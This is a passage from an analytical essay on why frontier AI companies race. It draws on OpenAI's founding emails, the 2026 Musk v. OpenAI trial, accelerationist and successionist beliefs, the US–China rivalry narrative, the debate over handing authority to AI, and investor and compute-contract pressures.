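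In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless its founders firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, but the others refused. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that they should put more work into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that they were not willing to destroy the world in a close race. But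 in the same reply he set out plans for custom chips, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 employees to 900 by the end of 2020. Musk resigned in February, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla instead.

These exchanges fit ambition better than greed, at least in Musk's case. He reportedly told the others that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and OpenAI says he later turned down several offers of equity. Someone who mainly wanted to profit from OpenAI would have had good reason to accept them. Fear of Google also explains less than it might seem to, because Musk himself judged that his departure left OpenAI with no chance of catching up.

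### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

The later companies came largely out of OpenAI. Seven of its former leaders founded Anthropic, and the court documents reveal much less about their reasons. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. This could describe ambition or a principled disagreement about safety. Either way, Amodei and his colleagues were unwilling to leave AI to OpenAI's leaders, so they created another frontier company.

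Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that, under questioning from his own lawyer that year, he claimed people could stop AI from "killing us all" only by keeping it from anyone who hoped to profit from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. In 2025 he had given a less lofty reason for taking part. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but even if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (*Making Sense of the Death Race*). He could see it happen without owning an AI company, so this wish explains his calm about the risk better than his decision to found xAI.

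Sutskever had written the warning about dictatorship in 2017 and, by his own later account, distrusted how Altman ran OpenAI. He too responded by starting a company. He left OpenAI in 2024, some months after he had helped its board remove Altman for a few days, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In its founding statement, the company promised to build superintelligence and no other product, and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

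### What the trial disclosed and decided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 28, 2026. Each side questioned the other's motives. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors, "What he cares about is Elon Musk being on top", according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyers focused on greed, confronting Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, with a line from his 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

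Altman testified that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that, according to Altman, Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman testified that he had worked with many start-ups and doubted Musk would step back, because leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

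That observation applies to Altman as well, and other witnesses criticized him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed accusing Altman in a 2023 memo to the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Helen Toner, a former board member, said the directors had also been concerned about his resistance to their oversight. Altman denied being dishonest. He and Musk had both sought to be chief executive in OpenAI's early years.

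The verdict settled none of this, because the nine jurors found only that Musk had sued too late. They reached that finding on May 18 after about two hours of deliberation. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury therefore never considered OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself tried to hire away its employees for a rival business, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

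### Reading motives from documents

Brockman's journal reads differently depending on which extracts are quoted. Musk's court filing quoted a November 2017 entry, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", as evidence that Brockman and Sutskever secretly planned a for-profit company without Musk. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of that day's notes, in which Sutskever says that his preferences are not set in stone and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. This weakens the suggestion of a settled plot. But the longer extracts also include "the true answer is that we want him out", and the hope that if they raised enough money they would have shown Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

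That last remark is good evidence of rivalry, because Brockman wrote it for himself, with nobody to impress. Emails between founders are weaker evidence. When Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015, he wanted Musk's support and Musk was already worried about DeepMind. Altman may have mentioned Google because he feared it himself, or because that was the best way to interest Musk. The testimony given in 2026 is weaker still, because the witnesses had billions of dollars and their reputations at stake. The worry about Musk's control is more credible than most of what they said, because Sutskever and Brockman had written about it nine years earlier.

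Documents are most useful for establishing what people asked for and what they did when others refused. Musk asked for initial control of OpenAI, left after he failed to get it, and later founded a competitor. His motive is less clear. He may have wanted power for its own sake or because he believed he would use it better than anyone else, and he might not know which himself.

### Karen Hao's account of Altman

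Journalists can partly fill these gaps by interviewing people who were there. The best-known case against Altman is Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes Altman as a gifted fundraiser and negotiator who gains power by telling different people what they want to hear. Hao reports that Brockman and Sutskever at first favoured Musk as chief executive of the planned for-profit company, but that Altman privately persuaded Brockman that Musk would be a dangerous choice, and Brockman then persuaded Sutskever. The September 2017 email is consistent with this account, in which both men were unsure whom to trust, and Sutskever's later memo contains similar complaints about Altman.

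Many of the people with the most to say about Altman left OpenAI after falling out with him, so their accounts call for some caution. His skill at winning power struggles explains why he, and not Musk, leads OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI races, since a company with a scheming leader could still develop AI slowly.

Hao makes a different argument about speed. She says that OpenAI's leaders chose to pursue AI by building ever larger models with ever more computing power, that this choice pushed competitors to do the same, and that AI could have developed in other ways. If she is right, a few people did set the pace, but Altman did not make the choice alone. In July 2017 Sutskever was already urging colleagues to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" and to increase spending on hardware exponentially. In December 2018 Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would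 not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### Would other people have done the same?

The emails about computing power support an important objection to the ambition account, which is that competition selects ambitious people, so anyone who replaced a founder would act much the same. *Making Sense of the Death Race* makes a version of this argument. In 2015 some people thought that controlling a superintelligent AI might be extremely difficult, but none of them founded OpenAI. The paper argues that people who fully understood the danger did not start AI companies, and that the founders had found some way to convince themselves that things would be fine. It also says that the people in charge are not especially reckless, since their overconfidence is normal for founders, although its consequences are much worse.

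OpenAI in 2017 is an unusually good case for the stricter substitution test, because we know who the most plausible alternative leader was. Musk wanted the job, nearly got it, and, according to his own emails, would have spent more money, and sooner. Brockman, another possible leader, was planning to increase the staff more than twentyfold. Under either of them, OpenAI would probably have moved about as fast as it did under Altman, if it had found the money. The emails give little evidence about whether it would have been more or less careful.

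Executives who did not found their companies also race. Sundar Pichai at Alphabet and Satya Nadella at Microsoft rose through companies that others had created, and both have spent enormous sums to keep up in AI. Once a race is under way, an ordinary wish to protect the business seems to be enough to make executives join it.

The objection is weaker when applied to the founding of the companies. When a chief executive leaves, the board appoints another, who may be just as ambitious, but no board appoints someone to found a company. Someone else might have seen the same opportunity, as many people did after ChatGPT, but in 2015 a large nonprofit devoted to building AGI was an odd thing to fund. Brockman's journal records Musk's surprise at having provided 70 percent of the cash contributions when he had expected to be one donor among several. Without Musk, or without Altman to propose it,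 OpenAI might well never have existed, and Anthropic probably wouldn't exist in its present form. Google would still have been working on AI, but with far less reason to hurry.

### Distrust and the trap

A defender of the structural account could accept all of this history and cite it as evidence. "It will happen anyway, so it had better not be Google" is the reasoning of someone in a trap. *Racing to the Precipice* defines enmity as how bad it is for a team when another team succeeds, and in its model teams with more enmity take less care. If Musk and Altman thought Google would use AGI badly, they were responding as the model predicts, and we need not assume that they wanted glory.

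One reply is that the founders distrusted particular people. Musk distrusted Page because of what Page had said about machines replacing humans. Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Musk because of how he had negotiated. Before that, they had been so keen to work with him that they offered to give up their shares and make themselves "easily firable". The founders might have had less to fear from a different head of Google or a less domineering co-founder. On this view, the strength of the enmity depends on who the competitors are, and the ambition account can explain part of it.

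Musk's own record complicates this reply. He distrusted DeepMind when Google owned it and OpenAI when Altman ran it, and each was ahead of anything he controlled at the time. He may therefore have distrusted whichever company was ahead, regardless of who ran it. We would expect this on the structural account, but also if he simply objects to any leader but himself.

Founding a company also adds a competitor. In the earlier example from the 2013 model, two teams with an enmity of 1 took every precaution. If a third team enters, each team's safety level falls to two thirds, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to about 33 percent. A founder could answer that the model assumes identical teams, and that his would be much more careful than the incumbents. He may be right, but OpenAI's founders believed the same about their company in 2015, and one of them, Sutskever, later left to found another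 that promised to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

A founder motivated only by fear of Google had other options. He could have pressed for regulation first, instead of putting off the letter until his own project was under way, or pushed for stronger outside oversight of DeepMind. Either might have failed, and a founder who expected that could have entered the race reluctantly. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the difficult decisions. A person like that would make the same choice whether he feared everyone else's AI or wanted to control AI himself.

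## Accelerationist, utopian and protective beliefs

People in the industry who believe fast AI development is right give four main reasons: that technological acceleration is good in itself, that delay leads to avoidable deaths, that machines would be acceptable successors to humanity, and that careful or democratic developers must stay ahead of worse ones. These beliefs lead to different responses to proposals that everyone slow down together.

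The two-company model shows why, because each belief changes a different payoff. The table starts from the earlier stag hunt (a 20 percent risk, *W* = 100, *L* = −100 and *D* = −900) and changes one number at a time.

| What the company's leaders believe | Both hold back | Builds alone | Holds back alone | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | −100 | −260 | −180 | Stag hunt |
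| Delay is itself a loss of 200 | −200 | −100 | −260 | −180 | Deadlock |
| AI replacing humanity is a loss of only 100 | 0 | 60 | −100 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| AI replacing humanity is a gain of 50 | 0 | 90 | −70 | 10 | Deadlock |
| A rival's victory is a loss of 600 | 0 | −100 | −660 | −380 | Stag hunt |

Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for a company that fears its rival, but the company must trust the rival more before holding back itself. If the rival's victory would be a loss of 600, the company needs to be about 74 percent sure that its rival will hold back too, compared with 44 percent in the original example.

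### Speed as a good and delay as a harm

The best-known argument for acceleration is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. It treats technology as the main source of human progress and names deceleration as an enemy. Jones (2023) reported in Fortune that Andreessen believes the human population could easily reach 50 billion or more, and grow far beyond that once people settle other planets.

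Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from the physics of how life began, in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. Its supporters conclude that people should help this process along by building larger and more intelligent civilizations. But a physical tendency isn't automatically good, just as the tendency of objects to fall isn't a reason to push them over.

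Someone who values acceleration for its own sake would refuse a mutual pause of almost any length, but should also be nearly as happy with a rival's breakthrough as with their own. This belief therefore explains why a person would fund the whole field and oppose regulating it much better than it explains why one company is desperate to beat another.

Andreessen's manifesto also makes a more ordinary argument, that slowing AI will cause deaths, which it calls a form of murder. This is the utopian belief, and Amodei gave its fullest version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he suggested AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Cures would help people whoever discovered them, so this belief raises both *W* and *L*, which has the same effect as increasing what a company loses by restraint.

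Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument for moving quickly before criticising the race. If aligned AI would bring great benefits, it is better to have them sooner, all else being equal. But all else may not be equal, because a slower pace might make disaster less likely.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then mean that 0.7 percent of people died, while extinction would kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10 percent and thinks another year of safety work would remove a tenth of it should therefore accept the pause, but someone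 who puts the risk at half a percent should not.

So the utopian belief leads to a deadlock only when it comes with optimism about the risk, or doubt that extra time would help. Amodei's proposals fit this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that the last thing he wanted was for AI's benefits to be slowed while its risks loomed large. But he was worried mostly about delays in approving new drugs, which typically takes regulators seven to eight years. He wanted compulsory outside testing of the most powerful AI models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and he wanted the government to have the power to block a release. His belief in AI's benefits leads him to want faster drug approval, but it doesn't obviously require faster AI development.

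### Machines as successors

Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* as the best account of this impulse. Davis proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose, and that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

A successionist who sees humanity's replacement by machines as a smaller loss than most people do may still want a general pause, but would break it given the chance. One who sees it as a gain has no reason to want a pause, unless they care which machines take over. If an unconscious or cruel successor would be a disaster, it might be worth waiting to build a better one.

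Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco express such views but doesn't think they are common. The people who run frontier companies show little sign of holding them, apart from Musk's report of what Larry Page said to him and Musk's own recent remarks. In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Teslo notes that by November 2026 Musk was saying that humanity would have met "a great success condition" for such a bootloader if superintelligence reached other stars.

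Musk feared this outcome when he helped found OpenAI, and he seemed to have accepted it when he was running SpaceXAI. If he built frontier AI under both beliefs, neither belief can explain much of why he does it.

### Staying ahead of someone worse

Frontier companies use the protective belief most. It holds that powerful AI is coming anyway, that whoever builds it first may gain lasting power over everyone else, and that careful or democratic actors should therefore build it first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the second of these claims the dominance doctrine. On this view, a company or country slightly ahead could use its models to do AI research and build better models so quickly that no one could catch up. It could then use that lead to develop new weapons, or defences that make a rival's weapons useless.

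In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying their adversaries advanced chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

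People who hold this belief should welcome a mutual pause if it covered the rival they fear and they could verify that the rival was complying, but they should reject one that covers only their own side. Aschenbrenner put restraint last, with the United States offering China a deal once it was clear that America would win, because China would then have no better option. If China reasons the same way, it has little reason to slow down before that point.

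A company can also apply the belief to other companies, which can speed it up even when it is already ahead. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* reports that after OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, Amodei, who then worked there, argued that it should extend its lead by scaling up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately. Several colleagues preferred to go more gradually. According to Hao, neither Google nor Meta was willing to spend on that scale until ChatGPT appeared, so the competitors OpenAI wanted to stay ahead of had hardly started.

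Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the argument for racing as it applies to countries. They model it as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They argue that these payoffs leave out most of the danger, such as a preventive war by the side about to lose, and that winning might not bring domination. If they are right, racing makes sense only for a country that is sure its opponent will race, and a country can influence whether its opponent does.

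### A family of ideologies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a single family of ideologies drives the pursuit of general AI. Their article *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) takes its name from transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements aim to transcend human limits through technology, give great weight to the very distant future, or both. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these ideas led companies to attempt a system that can do anything, instead of building tools with a defined purpose that engineers knew how to test.

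They have a lot of evidence, much of it about who knew and funded whom. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their early investor, through a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to start. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky got many people interested in general AI and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million, and that the foundation's founder joined Anthropic in 2025.

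Critics such as Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), object that the label lumps together people who disagree with each other. The objection is strong on the question of speed. Yudkowsky, whose influence Altman acknowledges, wants governments to shut down frontier development, while Andreessen's manifesto describes talk of existential risk as part of a campaign to demoralize society. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a safety group with effective altruist funding co-sponsored the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing it. Because the label covers both sides of that dispute, the ideology it describes can't explain why one side won.

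Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides think general AI is possible and could be wonderful, and disagree only about the danger. This is a reasonable explanation of why anyone set out to build it, but it fits the pioneers better than the companies that followed. Meta joined in after ChatGPT had shown there was a market, and Alibaba's chief executive has made general AI his company's main objective without any obvious influence from Californian futurists.

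Torres has since accused AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent (*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, 2026). That charge would be just as serious if the companies' only motive were profit rather than ideology.

### The race with China

The protective belief depends on there being a dangerous rival, and American companies usually name China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, argues that interested parties promoted and exaggerated this rivalry. According to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

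Others with something to sell or protect made similar arguments. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million defence contract. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

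Transformer also compares the story with China's actual plans. The country's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention general AI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading useful applications through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious national project would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction". The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the current name of the foundation that once supported OpenAI.

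The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a different objection in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that the contest has no finish line, because discoveries spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release proved that the approach could work, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. A company that speeds up may therefore speed up its competitors too. Arbel and Tokson admit that AI able to improve itself could give its owner a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit self-improvement.

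A false belief that a rival is racing can lead the rival to race. Suppose that China and the United States are in the original stag hunt from the table, and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back. Both should then hold back. If American officials become convinced that China is racing, and their estimate falls to 40 percent, they should build. Chinese officials see the new data centres and chip restrictions, lower their own estimate, and build too. The Americans now have good evidence for what they feared, although neither side's preferences have changed. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", and the spiral is an example of what international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

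A small piece of direct evidence supports this. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

The same facts also support the view that the rivalry is real. In July 2017, before most of the American speeches, China's government announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. When the news came out, Musk wrote privately to Brockman and Sutskever that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. He was not trying to persuade an official, so at least some of the fear was sincere. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build general AI. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent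 accounts.

China's modest plans are also weaker evidence than they look. American companies pursued general AI for years without a government plan for it. Chinese companies spend much less, but since 2022 the United States has stopped them from buying the best chips, so we can't tell how much they would spend if they could buy them. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself finds it plausible that the leader's advantage could at some point become permanent.

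The competition between American and Chinese companies seems real, but there is little evidence of a Chinese state project to seize a decisive lead. Fear of China also can't explain how the companies' own race began, because the rival that worried Altman and Musk in 2015 was Google. That fear came later, and it has mattered most as an argument against regulation and for public money.

### The dispute over human authority

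In November 2026 an argument broke out over whether some of the people building AI want it to take charge. Teslo calls this view "handoverism" and distinguishes it from successionism because, under handoverism, humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) cited anonymous sources who said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. She also cited an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

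Mills linked the view to remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems might one day direct human scientists. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that he had often argued for human control, and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

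Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

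Observers disagreed about whether to believe him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and said other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public and called the Axios framing uncharitable. He doubted that the slide, from 2023, had full corporate approval, but he thought none of the companies had a workable plan for keeping people in charge of a superintelligence.

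The remarks Mills quotes are mostly about particular tasks and don't show that Amodei wants AI to rule. His denial can't settle what his employees believe. Everyone involved also had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public six days earlier and its competitors could gain by looking more democratic.

Whether these employees think anyone can prevent a handover matters more to the race than whether they would welcome one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the direction of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Similarly, an employee of a large AI company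 told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now.

Someone who wants a handover to AI has good reason to go slowly, because the outcome would depend on the values of the AI that takes over, but anyone who thinks a handover is inevitable may see no point in slowing down. The belief that it is inevitable is premise 3 of the structural account, held here as a personal conviction, and years of working in a race could easily lead someone to it. Teslo says some people she has met in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

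### Beliefs that pay

Many of these beliefs suit the business interests of the people who hold them. Aschenbrenner's essay called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy, and soon afterwards he started a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to win, but each favours a policy that is good for its own business. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants tighter limits on selling chips to China.

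The beliefs may still be sincere. People find it easy to believe what makes them money, and investors prefer to fund people who already believe it. A better test of sincerity is whether anyone has acted on a belief when doing so seriously hurt their own interests.

Several people have acted on their belief in caution. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, but OpenAI later let him keep them. Both companies continued developing AI after they left.

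The protective belief has also cost a company money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese ownership, and one of its executives told the Financial Times that this would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The sacrifice was real but bearable for a company growing that fast, and it may have denied competitors a useful tool. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model until at least January 2027. The delay suggests that the company does not see speed as a duty.

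It is much harder to find anyone who gave up money or position to make AI go faster. This tells us little about whether accelerationists are sincere, because the market pays well for speeding up AI and they rarely have to choose between money and belief. But those same incentives limit how much the belief can explain. If speed is already profitable, a company may get much the same pace from believers and unbelievers. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026), whose headline is Futurism's paraphrase, reports that Amodei worries new employees aren't joining Anthropic for its mission.

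## Pressure from investors and other suppliers of capital

If speed is profitable, the people who fund a company have a reason to want it, whatever the company's leaders believe. This pressure can come from suppliers as well as shareholders. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to help finance the rent and, since November 20, 2026, has owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

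### How money could force speed

The argument has five steps:

1. Training and running frontier models costs more than the company earns, so it has to keep raising money.
2. Investors pay a price that assumes the company will be one of the leaders.
3. The company uses the money to sign contracts for computing power that last for years.
4. These contracts fix its costs, and only fast-growing revenue can cover them, which requires better models.
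5. If the company slows down, those who supply its capital can vote against its managers, enforce the contracts or refuse to provide more.

Because of step 2, a slowdown can reduce a company's value before the company loses any customers. Suppose a company would be worth $3 trillion if it led the industry and $300 billion if it fell behind. Investors who value it at $1 trillion are giving it about a 26 percent chance of leading. If a pause led them to lower that estimate to 10 percent, the company's value would fall to $570 billion. Employees who are partly paid in shares would lose money too, and some might leave for a rival.

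The contracts in step 3 are very large. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at a little over $20 billion a year. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Other published figures are lower, partly because they cover different commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion, which includes only future leases.

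Anthropic's customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic also warns that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, and that it might then lose access to computing power and have to repay debts early.

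A simple example shows why growth matters. Suppose a company has revenue of $70 billion a year. It owes $70 billion for computing power next year and $120 billion the year after, and its other costs are $20 billion a year. If revenue doubles each year, the company earns a profit of $50 billion next year and $140 billion the year after. If slower releases cut its growth to 25 percent a year, it loses about $33 billion over the two years. A company with $250 billion in the bank could cover that loss, but one with $10 billion would have to ask investors for more money just after its growth had disappointed them.

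Anthropic is now closer to the company with $250 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, still had $131 billion of it, and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. Zinner reports that its flotation brought in about $117 billion more after expenses. Step 1 has therefore recently been false for Anthropic, but it may become true again because most of the bills have not yet arrived. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

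### Control, dependence and anticipation

Investors have control if they can order a company to do something, for instance because they hold a majority of the votes, appoint the directors or can veto a decision. Investors without control still have power if the company depends on them, because they can refuse to fund the next round. This threat is stronger if the company needs money soon and has nobody else to ask.

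Investors may also influence a company without doing anything, because managers anticipate what they want. The economist Jeremy Stein modelled this in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers raise this year's profits at the expense of later ones to make the company look stronger. Investors know this and allow for it. But a manager who stopped would make the company look weaker than it was, because investors would still assume that its profits were inflated. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

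Something similar could happen with AI models. If investors expect a release every few months, a company that spends an extra three months testing a finished model may look as if it has no model ready. The company would then have a reason to release early, even if every investor privately favoured the testing.

The three kinds of influence leave different evidence. Control shows up in votes and dismissals, and dependence often shows up in the conditions of funding agreements. Anticipation may leave no evidence outside the managers' own notes, and it is hard to distinguish from their own wish to grow.

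### OpenAI's board dispute

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no legal power to stop this because a nonprofit controlled the business and its directors did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

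Four days later Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes this to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Microsoft provided OpenAI's computing power, and much of its investment was in credits for using that power. During the dispute, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, which was also willing to hire OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board resigned. If the directors had stayed, they could have kept their legal authority but might have lost nearly all of the company's staff.

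The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The employees had other reasons to sign the letter, including loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that barely explained itself. We can't tell from the letter how much each reason mattered. Sutskever signed it although he had voted to remove Altman.

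Investors therefore had no control over OpenAI, but the company depended on them and on employees who were also shareholders. It is less clear that they used this influence to make OpenAI go faster. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Investors in other industries might also have fought to keep a chief executive they believed in.

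The dispute briefly put a more cautious person in charge. The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Two months earlier he had written that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, the world should aim for 1 or 2. He held the job for about three days. Nobody dismissed him for wanting to go slowly, and he supported the settlement that brought Altman back. But to slow OpenAI down, he would have needed the cooperation of Microsoft and of employees who were ready to leave.

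### OpenAI's conversion

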